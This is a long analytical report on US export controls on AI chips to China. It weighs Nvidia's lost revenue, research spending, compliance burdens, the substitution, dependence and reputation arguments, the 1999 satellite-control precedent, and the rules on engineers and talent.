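Nvidia's total revenue grew 65 percent, to $215.9 billion, in the financial year that included the H20 restriction. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 26, 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. It reported $115.8 billion for the next quarter.

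### $7.9 billion from China and a forecast of nothing

In August 2026 Nvidia said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China" in its forecast for the next quarter. In its filing for the quarter that had just ended, it attributed $7.9 billion of revenue to customers headquartered in China. The figures are compatible because they cover different periods, products and places.

The forecast leaves out only data center processors. Nvidia can still expect to sell gaming cards and chips for cars in China. The $7.9 billion covers all purchases by Chinese companies, wherever they took delivery. It may include purchases by computer makers such as Lenovo, which assembles machines for buyers around the world.

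Gaming cards and cars cannot account for all of Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies that quarter. Nvidia puts those products in a division called Edge Computing, which earned $7.2 billion worldwide. Even if Chinese companies had bought everything Edge Computing sold, another $0.7 billion must have come from the data center division. The true amount must be much larger, since people in other countries buy gaming cards too. The data center division also sells networking equipment, and a Chinese company can receive advanced chips outside China if the supplier has a license.

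Nvidia also assumed no sales to China in its forecast, because it could not know which licenses the US government would grant or which purchases the Chinese government would permit. It made the same assumption in November 2026, when it forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

### Selling the same chips to someone else

Supporters of controls reply that Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so a chip refused to China goes to another customer. If the other customer pays almost the same price, Nvidia loses very little:

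lost revenue = number of chips × (price in China − price elsewhere)

Suppose Nvidia cannot sell 100,000 chips to China at $30,000 each. It loses $3 billion in revenue if nobody else buys them, but only $100 million if other buyers take them at $29,000 each.

There is good evidence that AI chips have been in short supply since 2025. When Nvidia (2025) reported its results that November, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that GPUs for cloud companies were sold out. In August 2026 Colette Kress, the finance chief, forecast growth of about 70 percent for the financial year ending in January 2028, limited only by the supply chain, according to *Nvidia Quartalszahlen*, a German stock-market report. Both executives had an incentive to describe demand as strong, but the doubling of Nvidia's revenue in a year supports their claims.

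In a shortage, the H20 may have been a poor use of scarce parts. Epoch AI's estimates of $18 billion for about 1.5 million chips imply a price of about $12,000 each. The H20 used the same large die as the H100, which sold for roughly $30,000, so Nvidia would have earned more by making H100s while customers were waiting for them.

The reply fails when demand is weak. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2022, when BIS issued its first AI chip rule, was 17 percent lower than a year earlier because sales of gaming cards had slumped. A similar slump now would be more dangerous, because Nvidia has promised to buy far more in advance. Its commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The new total is 1.8 times its revenue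 for the previous financial year. If American cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would badly need other customers, and Chinese buyers would be among the few large ones left.

Redirecting production does not help with finished chips that a company made for one market. Nvidia could use future wafers for other chips, but it could not turn a finished H20 into an H100. It eventually sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse only $180 million of the $4.5 billion charge it had taken on the H20. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its chip for China.

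Equipment makers have fewer alternatives because they sell to a small number of chip factories, which buy machines only when they expand or modernize. Lam Research, an American company whose machines etch circuits into silicon, said in October 2022 that the new controls would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Even so, China's share of its revenue rose from 31 percent in the financial year to June 2022 to 42 percent two years later, as Chinese factories bought machines that the controls still allowed. Those sales offset some of the loss, but some buyers were probably stockpiling, which cannot continue indefinitely.

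Smaller chip designers may not find other customers to replace those in China. Designing an advanced chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the first sale. A start-up that needs to sell 50,000 chips to recover that cost, and expected to sell 20,000 of them in China, may never begin the design if it can't sell there. A shortage of Nvidia chips helps such a company only if buyers consider its product an adequate substitute.

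### Research budgets and the next generation

Nvidia's accounts provide a direct test of the claim that lost sales reduce research. Nvidia estimated that the H20 restriction would cost it $8 billion in the quarter to July 2025. Under ITIF's fixed ratio, it would have cut research by about $1.4 billion. Instead, it raised research spending from $4.0 billion in the previous quarter to $4.3 billion, and a year later spent $7.1 billion in a quarter.

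Nvidia could do this because its research budget is small compared with its income. The $7.1 billion it spent on research was 7 percent of its revenue, well below the industry average, and in the same quarter it returned about $26 billion to shareholders. It can fund the research it considers worth doing and still have plenty of money left over. Losing Chinese sales would therefore reduce its research mainly by making some products less worth developing, not by leaving it short of cash.

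CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found the same trend across the industry. It covered the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index, and counted a company as affected if its managers had told investors that the controls affected it. In the two years after the October 2022 rules, research spending was 68 percent higher than in the previous two years at affected companies and 27 percent higher at unaffected ones. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, research spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others.

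The result does not show that the controls encouraged research. The companies that make AI chips were the most affected by the rules and also gained the most from the AI boom, so they would have diverged from other companies anyway. CSIS suggests three other explanations: government subsidies, continued cooperation with leading customers such as TSMC, and large market shares that protected profits. The result does rule out an outright fall in research spending at the affected companies as a group, but it cannot show whether they would have spent even more without the controls.

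Nvidia's products show no obvious sign of delay either. Its Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the one that includes the B200, earned nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments. Its engineers did have to spend some time designing several versions for China because of the controls, but the company's accounts do not list that cost separately.

Lost AI chip sales would also probably eliminate fewer jobs than ITIF's averages suggest. Its figures imply about $920,000 of revenue per job in the American chip industry. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees worldwide in January 2025 and about $3.6 million of revenue per employee, partly because TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. If Nvidia permanently lost $10 billion of sales, the industry average would imply almost 11,000 lost jobs, while Nvidia's own ratio would imply about 2,800. The estimates of jobs lost elsewhere are even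 less reliable, because they leave out people who find other work.

### The cost of complying

Companies also spend money proving that a sale is legal. In its 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the rule that makes foundries presume an advanced logic chip is an AI chip. It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, a third of the general limit. It also asked for an exemption for shared wafers, which let several designers split the cost of making a few hundred prototypes each. It said every such order carried a "substantial regulatory burden".

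Some of its complaints were about requirements that companies could hardly meet. A foundry might need a packaging company's statement about the finished product before it could send that company the unfinished chips. The rule was also unclear about whether to count dummy transistors, which do no calculation and only help the factory produce an even surface. These comments come from companies that bear the rule's costs, but anyone can check them against its text. The burden falls mostly on designers that are not on BIS's list of approved companies, so Nvidia, AMD and Apple largely avoid it.

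The January 2026 policy on the H200 added another kind of paperwork. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must supply data showing that the sale will not take factory capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American customers. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any intended remote users based in or controlled from China and seven other places. The law firm expects applications from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

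These conditions affect the short-supply reply because the required certification that American orders will not suffer is hard to give while American customers are waiting for chips. Certification becomes easier when demand weakens, which is also when a refusal would cost the company most. The policy therefore allows some of the sales that matter most to company revenue, if Washington and Beijing both approve.

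Smaller companies gain less from the new export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* points out that the cap on a product's shipments to China depends on its American sales, so a start-up must first win American customers from Nvidia and AMD. A chip made only for China could not be shipped there under this cap.

Uncertainty about the rules can cost more than the paperwork, as the H20 restriction showed. Companies also give up legal sales. Crosignani and colleagues found that after BIS listed one of a supplier's customers, the supplier ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. The suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to a listed company or be listed next.

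## Whether controls cost the United States its technological lead

American chip companies have kept raising their research budgets under the controls, but critics warn that the United States could lose its lead gradually as customers abroad choose other suppliers. They use the phrase "loss of leadership" for three separate claims. The substitution claim is that China, denied American chips, will build its own and later export them. The dependence claim is that selling China somewhat older chips keeps its developers on American technology and takes customers from Chinese chip makers. The reputation claim is that buyers in other countries will turn to suppliers that Washington can't cut off.

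### Substitution

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the first two claims. In early December 2026 he told US lawmakers that banning all chip sales to China would push the country to expand its own industry and give Huawei an opening, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

The controls cost the United States its lead only if they made China try harder than it otherwise would have. The Chinese government was already trying hard before the controls began. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion), and a second round in 2019 raised 204 billion more. A 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and basic materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chip for data centers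 in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted the company and four years before the first AI chip rule.

This money had made China only modestly more self-sufficient in chips by the time the rules took effect. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 16.7 percent of the chips the country used in 2021, up from 12.7 percent ten years earlier. Foreign-owned factories made more than half of those chips.

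Private demand changed much more after 2022. Chinese internet companies had little reason to accept a slower chip with immature software while they could buy Nvidia's best. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. The best argument that the controls encouraged substitution is that the customers Nvidia lost now report faults to Huawei and write software for its chips, which helps Huawei improve in a way that state funding could not.

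However, more demand only helps a chip maker that can produce more chips. Huawei's output in 2026 depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. If Tencent buys an H200 instead of an Ascend, Huawei can sell the Ascend to someone else, just as Nvidia can sell its scarce chips outside China. Expected demand matters more to investors deciding whether to build a memory plant that will open in three years. But Beijing can reassure them by telling Chinese companies what to buy, whether or not Washington allows exports.

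The chip controls have therefore probably sped up the design and adoption of Chinese chips. How quickly China can make them in large numbers depends more on the separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory, and selling H200s would not change those.

### Dependence and the pull of CUDA

US officials adopted the dependence argument when they relaxed the rules for the H200. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been blunter in July 2025, saying the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology, while keeping its best products from them.

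The argument relies largely on CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its graphics processors. CUDA includes a programming language based on C, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of tuned routines for common jobs such as multiplying matrices or moving data between chips. Most AI developers never write CUDA code directly, because they use PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls Nvidia's libraries.

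The difficulty of leaving CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, depends on the work. A developer can run an ordinary PyTorch model on Huawei's chips with few changes, because Huawei has written software that connects PyTorch to its own libraries. But developers of leading models write custom routines to get more performance from each chip, and they have to rewrite and retest those routines when they switch to a different one. They may also spend weeks looking for an error without knowing whether it is in their own code, Huawei's libraries or the chip.

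The cost of switching away from Nvidia's CUDA software is mostly fixed, so it weighs least on the biggest buyers. Suppose a switch takes 100 engineers a year at $300,000 each, or $30 million. That is 3 percent of a $1 billion annual chip budget, but more than the whole budget of a start-up that spends $20 million. Google trains its Gemini models without CUDA, on chips of its own design. Nvidia's hold is strongest on universities and small companies, and it weakens as large companies publish code that others can reuse.

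Some large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Meituan, have already done much of the work of adapting their models to Chinese chips. A supply of H200s might tempt such companies back to Nvidia for their next model, but they would still have the code and the experience.

Many other Chinese companies still rely on Nvidia. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell in China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that the rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. This is good evidence of dependence,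 but that dependence existed without large sales of H200s, so it does little to show that those sales are necessary.

### What Beijing let in

The dependence argument also holds only if the Chinese government lets its companies buy the chips, and Beijing has repeatedly discouraged them. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip had security flaws. Officials then urged companies to avoid it, reportedly provoked in part by Lutnick's remark about addiction.

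Beijing was slightly more flexible about the H200. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, on condition that most of each company's American allowance stay outside the mainland. CNA cites an earlier report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese processors for running models. That division makes sense for a government trying to build up Huawei, whose chips trail Nvidia's by more in training than in running models.

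By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in a Reuters story carried by CNA. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Hong Kong suits both countries' rules because American regulations count it as part of China, so the new review policy covers exports there, while Beijing can still treat the chips as outside the mainland.

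Nvidia has not published the number of H200s it shipped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25 and was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. If every sale had been an H200 at about $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips.

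That is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile, which would be worth about $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in earlier quarters or not yet recorded the sales, or the reported stockpile may be too high. In any case, the number that reached the mainland by late 2026 was probably in the tens of thousands. Fifty thousand H200s would add about 2.5 percent to the computing power that Epoch estimated China had at the end of 2025.

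Politicians have quoted much larger numbers. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Nvidia of selling nearly a million advanced chips to China. That is close to the 879,000 chips licensed by May 2026, but that total included AMD's chips, and the companies had not delivered most of them.

Beijing's restrictions hurt Chinese buyers who still wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA.

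### Added compute against added dependence

Analysts who oppose the sales accept that many Chinese developers prefer Nvidia, but they object that the United States would give up a large advantage in computing power for influence it may never get. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the AI computing power that the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. It estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times with no exports or smuggling. With unrestricted H200 sales, the estimate fell to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips Chinese companies bought and the numerical precision of their calculations.

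The lower end assumes more sales than the January 2026 policy permits or Beijing has accepted. Still, the calculation makes clear that supporters of the dependence argument must show that US sales would displace Chinese production. The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington did, so the sales would add to China's computing power without removing much Chinese production. Chris McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argued that Huawei produces too few chips for H200s to displace them.

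The H200s and MI325Xs licensed by May 2026 would give China about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. To offset that within a year, the sales would have to stop Huawei's production completely. The argument for selling is more plausible over a longer period. If Huawei would otherwise make 10 million H100-equivalents over the next five years, the sales would have to reduce that by only about 9 percent. Someone who expects AI to matter most in the 2030s could reasonably accept that trade, provided the sales did reduce Huawei's production by that much.

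Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2026 that China is determined to develop its own chip industry and that American sales would only help it in the meantime, according to the Korea Times. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in their having fewer chips, just as Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to them.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would fit the dependence argument better than selling them. A developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still uses CUDA every day, but Washington can end that access, while a chip sold to a company in Shanghai keeps working even if relations deteriorate. Rented chips were also a large part of China's supply. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that rented foreign data centers would provide nearly a third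 of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent.

In November 2026, BIS restricted the renting of remote access to AI chips but kept its more permissive policy on H200 sales. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express. Officials may have good reasons to limit this access, but the rule gives up some of the dependence they had cited when they allowed H200 sales.

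President Trump has suggested treating later chips like the H200. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip two or three years old is about a quarter to two-fifths as fast as the newest one.

### Foreign availability and the H200

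If a buyer can get an equally good product elsewhere, a control makes the seller lose a sale without denying the buyer anything. BIS has a formal test for this, called foreign availability, in part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations. The test is met when an item of comparable quality is actually available to a country from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective.

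The procedure covers items that BIS controls for national security reasons. BIS lists regional stability as its reason for controlling advanced AI chips, so the procedure doesn't appear to apply to them. The January 2026 rule has a looser test in its section on supercomputers and chip factories. Under that test, officials review an application case by case if a foreign item outside the license requirement "performs the same function." A slow chip can perform the same function as a fast one, so this test could be much easier to pass.

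The quality part of the full test is fairly easy to check for the H200. Huawei has published the performance of its chips and its plans to 2028:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Huawei's planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | |
| Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 3,200 | On sale since 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Late 2026 |
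| Ascend 960 | 16,000 | 9,600 | Late 2027 |

Among Huawei's chips, the Ascend 910C comes closest to the H200 in speed, and the 950DT comes closest in memory bandwidth. No Huawei chip on sale in late 2026 matches the H200 in both. The Ascend 960 would, if Huawei delivers it on time with the promised performance. These comparisons use peak figures, so the real gap is probably wider.

The H200 fails the quantity test more clearly. In about six months, Chinese companies applied for more than twice as many H200s and MI325Xs as the slower chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. A Chinese company that needs a few thousand processors to run models may well have a good alternative to the H200, but China as a whole did not have one in late 2026.

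### Buyers in other countries

The reputation claim is that companies in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and Switzerland could avoid American chips, even if those chips are better, because Washington might later block further sales or restrict how the companies use chips they have already bought. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, instead sets out the principle that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.

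Washington has given buyers reasons to worry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips some partner countries could buy, and the November 2026 rule added license requirements for five more countries. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused Washington of defining national security too broadly, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

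Unreliable supply drives customers away only if they can buy elsewhere, and so far Chinese sellers have offered very little. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei. Two months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal. Huawei can hardly supply many foreign customers while Chinese companies are short of chips.

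Washington has also discouraged sales of Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies using certain Ascend models risked breaking US rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A buyer in Riyadh who chose Huawei to escape American export controls could still face them. Designers in South Korea and Europe offer other AI chips, but they too rely on factories that use American equipment.

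The reputation claim is therefore weaker for now than its supporters suggest, though it could strengthen if Chinese production grows. It also conflicts with the dependence claim. A supplier gains leverage from dependent customers only if it might cut them off, and customers who expect that have a reason to leave. In December 2024, for example, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, which some chips contain, and suspended the ban a year later after a trade truce. Hindustan Times reports that China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so the ban was powerful, but it also encouraged other countries to look for new sources.

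### Commercial satellites after 1999

Critics of chip controls most often cite US export rules on commercial satellites. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite from the American company Loral crashed seconds after launch. Loral engineers led a review, and China received their findings without US government approval. Members of Congress feared that the advice could help China improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's list of munitions, effective March 1999.

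After the change, American makers needed State Department approval to export satellites to any country, including NATO allies, and even to discuss technical details with foreign customers or insurers. The rules also covered foreign satellites that contained even one listed American part, so European companies designed satellites without those parts. The French company Alcatel advertised satellites free of the American rules, and Chinese rockets launched two of them for Chinese and Hong Kong operators in 2005 and 2007.

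American companies lost a large part of their share of the commercial satellite market over the same period. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that it had fallen from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent. Industry counts based on revenue show a smaller decline, from a little over 60 percent to a little over 40.

How much of this the rules caused is in dispute, because American makers had other problems at the same time. Orders for large satellites collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, so each lost contract had a bigger effect on market share. European makers merged and had government support. Solar panels on an early series of Boeing satellites lost power in orbit, and Loral went bankrupt in 2003 after investing heavily in a satellite telephone network. Some analysts also blame the strong dollar, but the dollar fell sharply against the euro after 2002 and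 American companies did not win back their former share.

The best attempt to measure the effect was a 2007 Commerce Department survey, in which American space companies attributed about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the export rules. World revenue from making satellites was about $10 billion a year, so the lost sales equaled about 6 percentage points of market share. The American share had fallen by about 20 points, so on this estimate the rules caused less than a third of the decline.

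The estimate could be too high or too low. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame their losses on the existing ones. But they could not report contracts that customers never invited them to bid on, and those may have been the largest loss. The Commerce Department's figure also covers the whole space industry, including companies that made no satellites.

Congress decided that the satellite export controls were too broad. A law signed in January 2013 let the president return commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list, and they were moved in November 2014. Exports to China remained banned. China had meanwhile built up its own satellite industry and sold complete satellites to Nigeria and Venezuela, though Nigeria's failed within 18 months of its 2007 launch.

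### From satellites to chips

The satellite case is the strongest evidence for the reputation claim. Under the 1999 rules, American makers lost business in allied countries, where they had been winning contracts and where controls had little security benefit. The nearest equivalent for chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses worldwide. Controls aimed mainly at China do not give a buyer in Germany the same reason to switch away from American suppliers, but each country that BIS adds makes the chip controls more like the satellite rules.

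The French satellites also show that foreign competitors will remove American parts from their products if enough customers want them to. This would be much harder for AI chips, because satellite makers had to replace components, while a chip maker would have to replace the American machines and design software that the most advanced factories depend on. Even satellite makers struggled. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, some of which had ended up in satellites sold as free of American parts.

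European companies already made competitive satellites in 1999, so customers could switch at once. Nvidia has no foreign competitor of similar quality and capacity in late 2026, and its main challengers, such as AMD and Google, are American. The satellite market was also shrinking, so losing an order could close a factory line, whereas Nvidia has been able to sell its chips to other customers.

A glut of AI chips or a successful Ascend 960 would remove some of those differences. Customers might also return to American chips more easily than they returned to American satellites, because data centers replace AI chips every few years, while operators replace large satellites after about 15 years. A company that buys from Huawei in 2027 could go back to Nvidia by 2031, although it would have to pay to move its software again.

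## Access to talent

The objection that export controls reduce a country's access to talent covers four separate possibilities. American companies may find it harder to employ foreign engineers, and American citizens may lose jobs in foreign chip plants. Developers abroad may learn to build on other countries' products. Researchers, or whole research offices, may move to another country.

### Showing a chip design to a foreign engineer

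Suppose a company in California is designing a data center chip that will fall under 3A090, and one of its engineers is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. When she opens the design files, export law can treat the release of the technology to her as an export to China, even though nothing leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If the company would need a license to send the files to Shanghai, it would ordinarily need one before she could read them in California.

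Whether the deemed export rule applies to an engineer depends on immigration status. A Chinese engineer with a green card, which gives permanent residence, doesn't count as a foreign person, so the company can share controlled technical files with them freely. The rule covers technical information and source code, not the use of a finished product. An engineer who does count as a foreign person can still run programs on an H200 in a California data center, because that doesn't release the chip's design.

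BIS exempted AI chips from this rule from the beginning. In October 2022 it wrote that the new license requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or reexports." (A deemed reexport is a similar release in another country, for example to a Chinese engineer at a company in Israel.) BIS kept the exemption in 2023 and moved it to paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of section 742.6 of its regulations, *Regional stability*. The paragraph was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, five months after BIS changed its policy on the H200. The company in the example therefore needs no license under the AI chip controls to show her the design.

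For about a year the exemption had an accidental gap. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also put technology for computers containing the chips under an older national security control that applied to deemed exports. Under the rules, a company could show a British engineer the design of an AI chip without a license but might need one to show him the design of the server around it. A company or trade group pointed this out in its comments. BIS replied that it had not intended the control, and removed it in the 2023 revision.

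The exemption doesn't cover the weaker anti-terrorism controls on slower chips. According to *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's note on the 2022 rule, these controls apply to deemed exports unless the engineer already had lawful access to the same information. They mainly affect citizens of a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

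BIS has been stricter about some of the technology for making chips. In September 2024 it put export controls on technology for gate-all-around transistors, which chip makers use in their newest manufacturing processes. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The general exemption for deemed exports of this technology excludes people from countries in groups D:1 and D:5, which include China, and the regulations refer to a separate general license for them. The engineer in California might therefore be allowed to see the design of an AI chip but not the process for making its transistors.

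The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, included a limited exemption from its controls on the weights of advanced AI models. The exemption covered permanent, regular employees of companies from the United States and its closest partners, but not, for example, visiting students.

### What companies feared and what auditors feared

In its 2023 revision, BIS asked companies what would happen if it required licenses for deemed exports of AI chip technology. It also asked how they protect their technology and what foreign employees contribute to American leadership. The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents software companies, opposed a license requirement in January 2024, arguing that it could hinder innovation, disrupt work already under way and drive leading researchers to other countries.

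This was a forecast about a rule that BIS did not adopt. It is good evidence of what employers would resist, but not good evidence that the existing AI chip controls have made hiring harder. Most university research was at little risk in any case, because the regulations exclude technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research intended for publication.

In 2023 the Commerce Department's inspector general raised the opposite concern, warning that companies could reveal controlled chip technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license, which might let the technology reach China and weaken the controls. Emailing a design file to Shanghai would still be an ordinary export and need a license. This exemption matters for what engineers learn at work and remember if they later take a job in China.

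If most foreign engineers stay in the United States, the risk of losing technology through them is small, and a license requirement would mostly burden people who would have stayed anyway. The requirement might also lead more of them to leave, taking what they had learned with them, if it made their jobs harder to keep.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

BIS restricted people directly in October 2022, when it told US persons that they needed a license to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. A "US person" under the regulations is an American citizen or permanent resident, an American company, or anyone physically in the United States. Support means shipping or transferring equipment and other items that the export rules do not otherwise cover, helping someone else to do so, or servicing those items.

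Suppose a plant in Wuhan makes advanced memory chips with a Japanese machine that is outside US jurisdiction. A Japanese technician can repair it without a US license, but an American technician needs one, even if he lives in China and works for a Chinese company. BIS reviews such applications under a presumption of denial, except that it decides case by case when the plant's owner is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries.

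BIS based the restriction on its power under the Export Control Reform Act to control what Americans do to help foreign weapons programs. Such controls normally apply only to people who know that their work will contribute to a weapon. BIS argued that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so an American servicing a machine often can't tell where the chips will go. It therefore required a license whenever the chips were advanced enough, whatever their known use.

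BIS expected only five extra license applications a year from the main part of this restriction, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on AI chips and computers. The low estimate is a poor measure of how many people the restriction affected, because someone who expects a refusal may resign or change duties without applying.

Within days of the rule, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month, most of whom had come from Silicon Valley. Some later changed nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, was an American citizen when the rule appeared, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

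In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that the license requirement applies to Americans who authorize a shipment, carry it out or service the equipment, and it exempted clerical and administrative work. In a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS also exempted individual Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or close partner countries. These changes allowed some employees whom companies had withdrawn in October 2022 to return to work, so the first press reports probably exaggerate the lasting effect.

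These cases show that some Chinese companies lost experienced managers and engineers because of the restriction, but not how many they lost or how much the restriction slowed the plants. One commenter on the 2022 rule thought it did too little because American investors could still help Chinese companies recruit chip specialists from around the world. BIS agreed that this was a concern and pointed to a separate presidential order on American investment abroad.

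### Half of the world's AI researchers

As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang often made a broader argument about talent. At a company conference in Washington in October 2025, he said that half of the world's AI researchers come from China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*. He warned that the United States could fall behind, and said it had to remain a country where immigrants want to study and build careers. Zuhair's *NVIDIA CEO Urges U.S. to “Win Over” China’s AI Talent* reports a related argument that the United States should win these researchers over so that American technology becomes a global standard, like the dollar.

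Sarawak Tribune's *China home to 50% of world's AI researchers* gives the figure in a different form, describing Huang as saying on a visit to Beijing that China is home to half of the world's AI researchers. The two versions are very different claims, because a Chinese researcher at Google in California comes from China but does not work there.

The closest published match is the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the Paulson Institute, an American research institute that studies China. The tracker samples authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, and uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, compare its two editions:

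| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree from China | 29 percent | Nearly half |
| Working at a US institution | 59 percent | 42 percent |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11 percent | 28 percent |

If Huang was using this source, he was right about where researchers come from, but 28 percent of them were based in China, not half. The sample also covers only authors at one selective conference, so it leaves out most of the engineers who turn research into products and many researchers at companies that no longer publish their work.

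The argument about American products concerns people working in China, since an export license does not affect which chips a Chinese graduate uses at Google. The number of conference authors is a poor guide to whether selling to developers in China would keep them dependent on Nvidia's software. For example, a professor who publishes often may need a few dozen chips, while a ByteDance engineer who never publishes may choose the software for thousands.

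### Where leading researchers work

The AI chip controls cannot have caused the fall in the US share from 59 to 42 percent, because authors submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2022 in May of that year, five months before the first rule. The fall also does not necessarily mean that the United States is losing researchers. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,672 in 2022, so if the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working at US institutions rose by about a third.

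China's share grew partly because more of its graduates stayed at home. In 2019, 37 percent of the sampled authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked or studied in China and 56 percent in the United States. The 2022 edition does not give the equivalent figures, but the table allows an estimate. If nearly everyone at Chinese institutions had a Chinese degree, at least 56 percent of those graduates were in China in 2022 (28 percent divided by nearly half). The same calculation for 2019 (11 divided by 29) gives 38 percent, close to the reported 37 percent.

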